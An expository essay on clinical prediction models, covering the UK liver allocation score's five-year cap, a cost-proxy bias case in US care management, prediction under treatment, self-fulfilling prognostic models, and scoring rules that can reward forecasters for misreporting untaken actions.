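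A patient group had objected to the cap in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues quote its warning that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The developers said they chose five years because data for that period were readily available and data from longer follow-up were not.

Even five-year survival without a transplant is hard to estimate. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* update paper of November 2021, most patients die, receive a transplant or leave the list within two years, so there are few later deaths to base an estimate on. A 20-year horizon would require much more guesswork. But the five-year cap also relies on a guess, since it gives no weight to the years after that, which are the hardest to predict.

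The effect on younger patients is large. In the simulation of the score that the 2021 paper recommended, 78 of 556 livers went to people aged 17 to 39. That was enough for 38% of the people of that age on the list, compared with 63% of those in their sixties. The hepatologist Palak Trivedi exaggerated the effect in telling the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill.

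### Choosing a model by who receives the livers

Another fault in the score prompted the 2021 paper. The score uses separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, and Narayanan and colleagues report that, all else equal, it predicted that patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant than patients without cancer. As a result, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

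To fix this, the statisticians needed a new baseline, the survival curve that the models adjust up or down for each patient. Its shape depended heavily on which registration year they used as the reference, and they could not identify a correct year from the data. They therefore ran 14 simulations with different baselines and data, each distributing 559 donated livers among 1,194 registered patients, and compared the results.

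People with cancer made up 21% of the simulated waiting list. The version then in use put them first for only 5% of livers. The version with the most estimated life-years, 4,131, put them first for 3%, and the statisticians rejected it for giving them too little priority. They also rejected two versions that gave cancer patients too much. They recommended a version with an estimated 3,886 life-years. It put cancer patients first for 15% of livers and led to 48 deaths or removals from the list through worsening illness, compared with 51. For its baseline, the statisticians built survival curves from published death rates because curves estimated from the registry did not match what doctors saw.

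The life-year totals all come from one version of M1, so another version might have ranked the options differently. The choice of baseline still illustrates Douglas's argument, because the statisticians could not make it on statistical grounds alone and also considered which patients ought to receive livers. They had good reasons and recorded them, but a surgeon who sees only the finished score cannot tell that it reflects a view about cancer patients' fair share of livers.

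Correcting the score for people with liver cancer disadvantaged younger patients. People with liver cancer tend to be older, so the recommended version would have given 240 livers to patients in their sixties, compared with 208 in the actual allocation, and 37 to patients aged 17 to 29, compared with 49. The working group acknowledged this shift but still recommended the version. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022.

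### The scheme's defence and the 2025 review

Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the scheme did what its designers intended. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival from registration improved, and survival after transplantation did not get worse. Preventing deaths on the waiting list is a strong argument for any allocation rule, and it benefits patients of every age who are close to death.

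Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of registration. It was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. The scheme also replaced regional sharing with a national list when it introduced the score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the list explains part of the early improvement. None of these measures would detect a loss of life-years beyond the fifth year, so they can't show whether the complaint about younger patients is right.

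One reader of their essay objected that a system with too few organs needs some ranking rule, and that the old severity score was a statistical rule too. That is true, so dropping the prediction would not have made the system neutral. Ranking by severity also involves choosing an outcome, in this case death without a transplant.

In 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations jointly asked for more weight on life-years beyond the cap and for quality of life to count. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in early adulthood. One patient who waited more than three years recalled that by the second year they could do nothing but nap on the sofa. A score that counts only survival treats that time the same as time in good health.

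PSC Support's *NLOS* response to the draft report describes the reviewers' main recommendations, which include a simpler score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. The reviewers also advised against using age as an unadjusted variable and called for an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's priority. Scoring patients by need would give up the goal of getting the most life out of each liver, but the practical loss may be small because the capped score already measured mostly need.

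NHS Blood and Transplant had not made the changes by the end of 2025. Its October 2025 policy still ranks most patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which still includes age. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2024 modelling study, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. This may be slow, because PSC Support complained that some previously agreed adjustments had waited more than five years to be implemented.

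### An American algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case of a badly chosen outcome. US hospitals used a commercial model to select patients for extra help with complex health problems. They wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted each patient's medical costs over the following year, which are easy to measure from insurers' records. The model did not use race as an input.

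They compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital with the patients' later costs and illnesses. Black and White patients with the same score had about the same costs, so the model was well calibrated for the outcome it predicted. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, they had 26% more chronic illnesses than the White patients.

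The reason was unequal care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more difficulty getting treatment. The model correctly predicted that the health system would spend less on them, and the hospital treated low spending as a sign of good health. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting equally sick patients regardless of race would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

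They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome and using neither race as an input nor a quota. When a model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% when the outcome was avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. Working with Obermeyer's team, it tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the number of excess chronic illnesses among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. New York State's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the tool, asking it to stop using the model unless it could show that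 the model did not discriminate. Obermeyer and several colleagues later published a guide for health organisations, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which advises them to write down the outcome they would ideally predict and compare it with the one their model predicts.

### What the user cares about and what the data record

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides a general framework for these cases. Y* is the outcome the decision-maker cares about, which the data often do not record, and Y is the recorded stand-in, or proxy, that the model learns to predict. X is the information in the record, Z is what only the human can see, such as a patient's appearance, and D is the decision. Arrows between these variables represent causes. X and Z influence a doctor's decision, while the model's prediction depends only on X. The decision can change both Y* and Y.

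The diagram divides the builder's task into prediction and measurement, which need different evidence. Prediction is the step from X to Y, and the usual calibration and discrimination metrics test it. Measurement is the link between Y and Y*, which those metrics do not test. The cost model predicted Y well, but its Y was a poor measure of Y*. More data would not have helped, because the model would have learned more precisely how unequal care affects spending.

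Random recording errors in a proxy mostly make a model less accurate, but errors that affect one group more than another change who gets chosen. Past decisions limit the data, because once a patient receives a liver, nobody can observe how long they would have survived without it. A decision can also move the proxy and the real outcome in different directions. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a medical programme that improves patients' health while raising their costs, so that a model trained on costs would treat successful care as a sign of worsening need. When the outcome depends on treatment, a prediction is hard to interpret without knowing which treatment it assumes.

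The cap on the liver score is a simpler proxy problem. Y* is all the life a transplant adds, and Y is the part that falls within five years. Unlike cost, Y is part of Y*, so a builder can keep it and add the life gained after five years.

### Predicting several outcomes and letting the user weigh them

One way to do that is to report several outcomes separately. For each patient, a liver model could estimate the days gained within five years, the years gained afterwards, and quality of life with and without a transplant. The user would then choose the weights. If B₁ is the expected benefit within five years and B₂ the expected benefit later, the ranking score becomes

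B₁ + w · B₂

where w is the value of a later year relative to an early one. The current score sets w at zero. Suppose a younger patient gains 1.7 years less than an older patient within five years but five years more afterwards. The younger patient ranks first whenever w is above about a third. Doctors, patients and officials can argue about whether a later year is worth a third of an early one. They can also choose a low w because they distrust the long-range predictions, and can raise it when better data arrive. Nobody has to retrain the models.

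Separate averages are not enough if the value of one outcome depends on another. Suppose half of the recipients live ten years in full health, and the other half live two years at half the normal quality of life. Multiplying average survival (six years) by average quality (0.75) gives 4.5 healthy years. The true average is higher, at 5.5, because the people who live longer also have a better quality of life. A builder who expects users to combine length and quality of life must therefore predict the combination, or how the two vary together.

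This remedy also depends on what builders can measure. The American researchers could replace cost with chronic illnesses because the records contained both. The reviewers found few validated tools for measuring quality of life on the liver waiting list. Builders who add it must also decide how it affects priority. They could treat poor quality of life while waiting as a need, which would move a patient up the list. If the score instead rewards good quality of life after the operation, it can give disabled people lower priority, as Narayanan and colleagues warn about such adjustments in general.

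A national list must also use one set of weights for everyone, because the weights decide who goes first. The user is in effect the committee that sets the policy, so separate predictions help patients only if the committee consults them and publishes the weights. The manufacturer's combined target in the American case reduced the bias, but a hospital that received only the combined score could not change the balance between health and cost.

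Removing age from the inputs is a more common suggestion and easier to explain to the public. But it would leave the five-year cap in place, and other inputs that vary with age could still produce part of the effect. Narayanan and colleagues prefer collecting better data, or setting an explicit target for the ages of recipients and maximising benefit subject to that target. An age target is as much a value judgement as the cap, but people can see it and object to it.

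Leaving some decisions to doctors is another partial remedy. About half of donated livers come from people whose hearts have stopped, and these go to transplant centres rather than to named patients, so the centre's doctors choose the recipient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some patients with low scores and wants to keep it until a revised system has proved fair. Doctors can consider exhaustion, constant itching or a lost career, which the score omits. But their choices also depend on their own values, and a patient at another centre might get a different decision.

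## Which treatment a prediction assumes

A model can lead to the wrong treatment even when it predicts the right outcome. It learns from records of patients whom doctors were already treating, so a predicted risk of 10% is the risk for someone who continues to receive similar care. A user deciding whether to start a drug needs two different estimates, the risk with the drug and the risk without it.

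### Risk under current care

When a builder ignores treatment, the model estimates what *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls risk "under current care". One of the paper's examples is a model of deaths from pneumonia, built to find low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively and most had recovered. Sending these patients home because of that prediction would have denied them the treatment that probably kept their risk low.

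QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to offer statins, has a similar problem. It estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, but its builders ignored statins that patients started during those ten years. Some people may have a low score only because similar patients in the data later started statins.

Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, measured how much statins affect the accuracy of two American calculators. PREVENT is the American Heart Association's 2023 model. The pooled cohort equations are the older calculator published with the 2013 heart guidelines. The study followed 193,885 members of a Californian health system for up to ten years from 2013. They were 40 to 75 years old and had no diabetes, no history of cardiovascular disease and no recent statin prescription.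 Almost half (48.8%) filled at least one statin prescription during the study. These are the results for people whose predicted risk was between 7.5% and 10%:

| Calculator | Average predicted risk | Observed, everyone | Observed, no statin | Observed, some statin use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Pooled cohort equations | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |

PREVENT looks well calibrated for the whole group because its prediction is close to the average of two very different rates, 6.1% for people who took a statin at some point and 13.5% for people who never did. The figures imply that about 73% of the people in its row took one, which gives an average of about 8.1% (0.73 × 6.1% + 0.27 × 13.5%). But a decision about starting a statin depends on the risk without one, which PREVENT underestimated.

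The pooled cohort equations predicted nearly twice the observed risk for the whole group, but their predictions were close to the observed risk for people who took no statin. This partly changes how to interpret the earlier finding that the 2013 calculator overestimates risk. Lee and colleagues mention increased use of preventive treatment as one proposed explanation for the overestimate. A calculator can overestimate risk for people under current care and still be about right for someone deciding whether to start treatment.

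The 13.5% is probably not an exact measure of untreated risk. Patients and doctors chose who took statins, and those who started may have had risk factors that neither calculator includes. The study also grouped people by whether they filled a statin prescription during follow-up. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to fill one beforehand, so early heart attacks tended to be counted in the group without statins. Van Geloven and colleagues warn about this error, called immortal time bias. Adjusting for deaths from other causes also lowers the 13.5% to 10.1%, which is still above the predicted 8.6%. The size of PREVENT's error is therefore uncertain, but Lee and colleagues conclude that relying on it alone may leave some people undertreated. Guideline panels could partly compensate by lowering the cut-off for statins.

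### Why the patient at highest risk need not gain most

A patient's untreated risk alone doesn't determine how much treatment would help. If r₀ is the risk without treatment and r₁ is the risk with it, the benefit is r₀ − r₁. When a drug prevents the same share R of events in everyone, the benefit is R · r₀, so the patients at highest risk gain most, and ranking patients by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit. The two rankings can differ when R varies between patients.

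Statins work mainly by lowering LDL cholesterol, so R depends on how much LDL a person has to lose. Suppose that a statin removes 40% of a person's LDL, and that each reduction of 1 mmol/L lowers cardiovascular risk by a quarter. Consider two patients:

| | Risk without a statin | LDL | LDL reduction | Risk with a statin | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 12% | 2.0 mmol/L | 0.8 mmol/L | 9.5% | 2.5 points |
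| Second patient | 9% | 4.5 mmol/L | 1.8 mmol/L | 5.4% | 3.6 points |

A doctor who prescribes statins to patients whose risk is 10% or more will treat the first patient but not the second, although the second would benefit more.

*Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this happens in China, using survey data from 7,287 adults who represent 324.6 million people. Treating everyone with a ten-year risk of at least 10% would cover 50.3 million people and prevent 2.16 million cardiovascular events. Treating everyone with a predicted benefit of at least 3.4 percentage points would cover 49.2 million and prevent 2.19 million. The totals are almost the same, but only 68.9% of the people who qualify under either rule qualify under both. The risk rule leaves out 8.6 million people who meet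 the benefit threshold and includes 9.7 million who don't.

Risk was therefore a good substitute for benefit in the population as a whole, and the choice of rule mattered mostly for the 18 million people who qualified under only one. The model also assumes that statins help only by lowering LDL. If they also help in other ways, it underestimates the benefit for people with low LDL.

The difference may be larger for other treatments. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of SPRINT, a randomised trial of intensive blood pressure treatment, that used machine learning to estimate the treatment's effect for people with different characteristics. Intensive treatment lowered cardiovascular risk by an estimated 1.65 percentage points among people with a systolic blood pressure of at least 130, the usual high-risk group, and by an estimated 9.36 points among people whom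 the method expected to benefit. These are a model's estimates from one trial, and nobody had yet used the method to select new patients and recorded their cardiovascular events.

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, tried ranking patients by benefit in practice. Their programme offers help with medicines, appointments and social needs to people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. They point out that an unconscious patient on a ventilator has high predicted costs but can't use this help, while it might help someone who has just started insulin avoid a crisis. Some clinics in Washington State kept ranking patients by their risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. Others switched to ranking the same high-risk group by how much the programme would probably reduce that risk. Clinics that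 switched had 92.4 fewer such visits per 1,000 member-months than expected from the trend at the other clinics.

The result is encouraging but not conclusive. The organisations chose which clinics would switch instead of assigning them at random, and some of the researchers work for the company that provides the service.

### How a harmful policy can make a model look more accurate

Ranking by risk can do the most damage when doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has given palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and decides to treat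 only the patients with the better outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

In an invented example, half the patients have fast-growing tumours. Their risk of dying within six months is 50% with radiotherapy and 80% without it. For the other half, whose tumours grow slowly, the risk is 30% with radiotherapy and 40% without it. The model was trained on patients who all had radiotherapy, so it predicts 50% and 30%, and both predictions are correct if every patient gets radiotherapy.

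With 100 patients of each kind, 50 + 30 = 80 of the 200 die when the centre treats everyone, or 40%. Under the new policy, 80 + 30 = 110 die, or 55%.

The model's discrimination improved after the change. Before the change, there were 80 deaths and 120 survivors, giving 9,600 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The model ranked 50 × 70 = 3,500 pairs correctly and tied on 4,600. Ties count as half, so the AUROC was (3,500 + 2,300)/9,600, or about 0.60. After the change, there were 110 deaths and 90 survivors, giving 9,900 pairs. The model ranked 80 × 70 = 5,600 correctly and tied on 3,700, so the AUROC was about 0.75. Withholding treatment caused more deaths among the patients with the worse prediction, so growth rate predicted death better than before.

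The same calculation for all four possible policies gives:

| Who receives radiotherapy | Deaths, fast-growing | Deaths, slow-growing | Deaths overall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 30% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only fast-growing | 50% | 40% | 45% | 0.55 |
| Only slow-growing | 80% | 30% | 55% | 0.75 |
| No one | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.71 |

The two policies with the fewest deaths have the lowest AUROCs, so someone who checked only the AUROC might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that was saving lives. If a centre that had treated no one started treating patients with fast-growing tumours, deaths would fall from 60% to 45% and the AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.55.

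The general result concerns a model with one yes-or-no feature x, such as whether a tumour grows fast. It assumes that the old policy treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Let Y = 1 mean survival, and write Y₁ and Y₀ for a patient's outcome with and without treatment. The new policy harms group x if it withdraws treatment from that group and

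P(Y₁ = 1 | x) > P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

Deploying a model also harms a group if it leads doctors to start a treatment that lowers the group's survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before. They prove that a model is always self-fulfilling when doctors treat only the patients with the better predicted survival and the treatment doesn't lower survival in either group. If everyone was treated before, the group with the worse outlook loses the treatment and does worse or the same. If no one was treated before, the group with the better outlook gains the treatment and does better or the same. The gap between the groups can't shrink in either case, so a high AUROC after deployment can accompany harm or benefit.

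In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models also appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and sometimes the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

Checking calibration would have revealed a problem at the cancer centre, because 80% of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% now die. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The retrained model would correctly predict risks of 80% and 30% under the new policy, and the centre would keep withholding treatment from the patients who need it most.

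Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for the treatment decision. Calibration before deployment means that each group's predicted risk equals its old death rate, and calibration afterwards means that the same prediction equals its new death rate, so the two death rates must be equal. For each group, then, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect on the outcome.

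"Useless" here refers only to the outcome the model predicts. If radiotherapy did nothing for slow-growing tumours, a model that led doctors to stop giving it to those patients would stay calibrated and still spare them the side effects. The result is also no criticism of ADNEX or a rain forecast. Forecasts of events the user can't influence should stay calibrated, and surgery doesn't change whether a tumour was malignant, just as an umbrella doesn't stop the rain. If the user acts to prevent the event, unchanged calibration is a sign that the action isn't working or that nobody has changed what they do.

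Real hospitals usually treat some patients and not others, they use many features, and other things change when the model is introduced. The proofs don't cover those cases, but they are enough to show that accuracy after deployment can't by itself establish that a model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring such software after release mostly concerns predictive performance.

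### Estimating the risk with and without treatment

The remedy is to predict what would happen under each treatment the user might choose, which researchers call prediction under intervention. The expected utility of an action then uses a separate probability for each action:

EU(a) = pₐ · u(a, 1) + (1 − pₐ) · u(a, 0)

The UK's liver score already has this form, since one of its models estimates survival with a transplant and the other survival without one.

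With both numbers, patients can apply their own values, and the builder doesn't need to know what those values are. Suppose a patient at the cancer centre considers the side effects of radiotherapy as bad as a 15-point increase in the risk of death. That patient should accept treatment for a fast-growing tumour, where it lowers the risk by 30 points, and refuse it for a slow-growing one, where it lowers the risk by 10. If every patient felt this way, the best policy would be to treat only fast-growing tumours, the policy with the lowest AUROC in the table. A patient who considers the side effects only as bad as a 5-point increase should accept treatment for either tumour.

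Sometimes one of the two risks is enough to decide whether to treat. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a patient whose risk without treatment is very low may not need it, however well it works.

The obvious ways of getting these numbers from ordinary medical records can go badly wrong. One is to include treatment as an input and switch it on and off. PREDICT, a New Zealand model built from the records of more than 400,000 people, includes blood pressure medication as an input. Van Geloven and colleagues used it to predict the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, and got 15%. When they changed only the medication to "no", the predicted risk fell to 11%. It probably fell because doctors prescribe the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, and not because she would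 be safer without the tablets. This is called confounding, where something affects both who gets the treatment and who gets ill.

Training the model only on people who don't take the medication doesn't help, because the model would again give her a risk of about 11%, based on people who are probably healthier than she is. Builders often restrict their data like this. A systematic review covered 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide who should receive it.

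A model can also hide part of a factor's effect by including that factor's consequences as inputs. A British study of 17 million adults appeared to show that smokers were less likely to die of COVID-19, probably in part because the model adjusted for lung diseases that smoking causes. The researchers had warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but France nearly left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

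A builder who wants to avoid these errors needs more data than an ordinary model requires. The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and when each patient started and stopped treatment. Follow-up has to begin when the treatment decision is made, and the inputs must come from before treatment. The final model can still be simple, because doctors don't have to enter the variables used only to correct for confounding. The hardest requirement is that no important confounder is missing, because nobody can prove that from the data. *From algorithms to action* (2024) recommends drawing a diagram of the assumed causes and testing how much the results would change if the diagram left something out.

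Many builders take the treatment effect from randomised trials and fix it inside a model that they otherwise train on ordinary records. This keeps PREDICT's misleading association out of the model, but Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that such a model can count the same benefit twice when patients come back. Suppose a man has a 20% risk and a systolic blood pressure of 140. A drug that works only by lowering blood pressure brings his pressure down to 130 and cuts his risk by a fifth, to 16%. At his next visit, the model predicts 16% from the lower blood pressure, then takes off another fifth because he is on the drug, giving 12.8% when his real risk is still 16%.

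One solution is to keep using the blood pressure from before treatment. Sperrin and colleagues tested this on the records of 4 million people in the UK, and it removed the inconsistency without making the model worse at ranking patients. This approach becomes impractical when many treatments affect many risk factors, and records rarely show who has changed their diet or started exercising. For those cases, the researchers model each intervention through its effect on risk factors such as blood pressure and weight. This assumes that two interventions with the same effect on the risk factors also have the same effect on the disease, which may not be true.

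Trials can also supply both risks directly, because randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups comparable on average. *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment* used the SPRINT and ACCORD trials to estimate separately how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk of cardiovascular events or death and how much it raises the risk of serious side effects. But trials are often too small for detailed individual predictions, and they exclude many of the patients doctors see. If participants stop taking the drug, a trial also doesn't directly show the risk under continued treatment.

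A hospital can also use a randomised trial to compare policies without predicting either risk. *From algorithms to action* explains that the average outcome among patients whose random assignment matched a policy estimates how that policy would perform. In a trial at the cancer centre, the patients who match "treat only slow-growing tumours" are the untreated ones with fast-growing tumours and the treated ones with slow-growing tumours. Their death rates are 80% and 30%, so the policy's estimated death rate is 55%. The estimate for the opposite policy is 45%, so the trial would have exposed the mistake before anyone lost treatment because of it.

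This estimate assumes that everybody follows the policy. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes that clinicians may change a recommendation and patients may not receive the treatment their doctor intended, so the same model and cut-off can have different results in different hospitals. A trial that randomly gives some groups of clinicians access to the model measures its effect, including these departures from the policy. According to *From algorithms to action*, an ordinary risk model may be enough when such a trial is cheap, provided the trial is done before the model enters general use.

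### Forecasts that depend on the action

Predicting the outcome under each action can also solve a logical problem. In some situations, no single forecast can be correct, because people respond to it in a way that makes it wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. If the forecast is 90%, officials act and there are few cases. If the forecast is 10%, they do nothing and there are many.

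A conditional forecast gives one prediction for each action, here many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions are correct whatever the officials decide. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of future pollution instead of guessing which level governments will choose.

Boeken and colleagues call the target of such a forecast forecast-invariant when

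P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Here A is the action, Y is the outcome, and do(F) means that somebody issues the forecast F. Once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. A kind of converse also holds. If a forecaster knows only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the action blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome.

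The first condition fails if people respond to the forecast in ways that the stated action doesn't cover. An alarming COVID-19 forecast might lead people to stay home without any order from officials. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Predicting the risk at each interest rate could account for that effect, but not for customers who learn how the model works and change their payment patterns to get a better score. A forecaster can sometimes add such responses to the list of actions, but only if they anticipate them.

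Confounding violates the second condition. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but their doctors can see that 50 are frail. With treatment, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others would die. Doctors previously treated only the patients who weren't frail, so the death rate among treated patients was 20%. If a model predicts a 20% death rate with treatment and doctors respond by treating everyone, the rate among treated patients rises to 40%. Acting on the forecast therefore changes the death rate it was meant to predict, even though the forecast was conditional on treatment.

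A prediction under intervention would have given 40% from the start, because it estimates what would happen if all 100 patients had the treatment. That figure doesn't depend on whom the doctors choose to treat. The figure is still an average, so a doctor who can see that a patient is frail should expect a higher risk for that patient.

Conditional forecasts are harder to check than ordinary ones. If officials impose distancing, nobody finds out how many cases there would have been without it, so it is difficult to reward a forecaster for honestly predicting cases both with and without distancing.

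## Scoring a forecaster whose forecast changes the decision

When a user picks one treatment after seeing a forecast for each, the other forecasts go unchecked. Forecasters who earn more for being accurate can therefore gain by lying about a treatment that nobody will try.

### How pay for accuracy can favour the worse action

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1, and the user takes whichever has the higher reported chance of success. The forecaster knows both probabilities and is scored by −(p − y)², the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better. Here p is the reported probability of success for the action taken, and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

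| Report for A | Report for B | User takes | Forecaster's expected pay | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | −0.24 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | −0.09 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | B | −0.39 | 10% |

In the first row, the forecaster tells the truth and has an expected score of −(0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = −0.24. In the second row, the forecaster understates A, so the user takes B, and the expected score rises to −(0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = −0.09. The forecaster isn't penalized for the lie because the user never tries A. The forecast for B is true, so the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated even after a thousand cases. Overstating B, as in the third row, also leads the user to choose B, but the results would then show that the forecast was false.

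The Brier score still rewards honesty about whichever action the user takes. But an honest forecaster's expected penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the action's chance of success. This penalty is largest for an action that succeeds half the time and zero for one that always fails. With two actions, the forecaster prefers the user to take the worse one whenever the two chances of success add up to less than 1.

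In medicine, the patients who meet that condition are those with a poor outlook. At the hypothetical cancer centre, 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. A forecaster rewarded by the Brier score expects to score −0.25 if these patients have radiotherapy and −0.16 if they don't. For slow-growing tumours, survival is 70% with radiotherapy and 60% without it, and the expected scores are −0.21 and −0.24. The forecaster therefore gains by persuading the centre to adopt its harmful policy of treating only slow-growing tumours.

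Training a model only on old records creates no such incentive, because its forecasts can't change the records. But selection can favour steering without anyone intending it, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the possible causes. Suppose a hospital tries two vendors' models on its own patients and keeps the one with the better Brier score. If one model reports the truth in the example above and the other understates A, the hospital will keep the second.

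### The impossibility result of Othman and Sandholm

Switching to another standard score doesn't help. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved this in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) for a forecaster who cares only about the score and a user who consults no one else, always takes the action with the best forecast, and sees only that action's outcome. No symmetric score can simultaneously ensure that the user takes the best action, make honesty about that action strictly the forecaster's best policy, and give the forecaster no reason to lie about the other actions.

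A score is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" doesn't change it. The Brier score is symmetric, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under any symmetric score, honest forecasts get the same expected score for an action that succeeds 90% of the time as for one that succeeds 10% of the time, because the two are equally predictable. If the score is also strictly proper, an honest forecast for an action that succeeds 60% of the time gets a worse expected score than either. The lie about A therefore improves the forecaster's expected score under every symmetric, strictly proper score.

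A scorer who doesn't know which outcomes the user prefers defaults to symmetric scores. Othman and Sandholm found asymmetric scores that work when there are only two outcomes and everyone knows which is good.

Even an asymmetric score can't guarantee honesty about actions the user will never take. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove this in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* by comparing two forecasters who disagree only about such an action. Any given report earns both the same expected pay, so the same report is best for both, even though it can't match both of their beliefs.

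### Five ways to restore honesty

Each remedy relaxes one of Othman and Sandholm's assumptions:

| Scheme | Must the scorer know the user's utility function? | What the scorer must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice with a reweighted score | No | The outcome, and the probability with which the user chose that action |
| A share of the user's utility | Yes | The utility the user obtained |
| Utility plus a bonus for accuracy | Yes, and a minimum gap between actions | The outcome and its utility |
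| Competing forecasters | No | The outcome, and reports from at least two forecasters |
| Distance from observed frequencies | No | At least two comparable cases for each action taken |

None of these schemes requires the forecaster to know the utility function beforehand. When pay depends on utility, the forecaster can learn from the payment rule which outcomes are worth more.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) mentions another option, scoring forecasters on a proxy or on something observed before the decision. One example is a laboratory result from before treatment, which the doctor's choice can't change. But skill at predicting laboratory results may be weak evidence of skill at predicting the effects of treatment.

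### Choosing at random and reweighting the score

If the user sometimes takes each action, every forecast has some chance of being tested, but this alone doesn't make truthful reporting the best strategy. Suppose the user takes the action with the higher report 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Truthful reporting then scores −0.225 on average, and reporting A as 0.05 still scores higher, at −0.135.

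Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve this by dividing the score by the probability of the action taken. If the user takes an action a tenth of the time, the forecast for it counts ten times as much when that action is taken. The forecaster's expected score is then the sum of the expected scores for both actions, whichever the user favours. An honest forecast has an expected score of −0.24 − 0.09 = −0.33, while lying about A gives −0.54 − 0.09 = −0.63. The 2014 paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. If any question might be marked, and the less likely ones carry more weight, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

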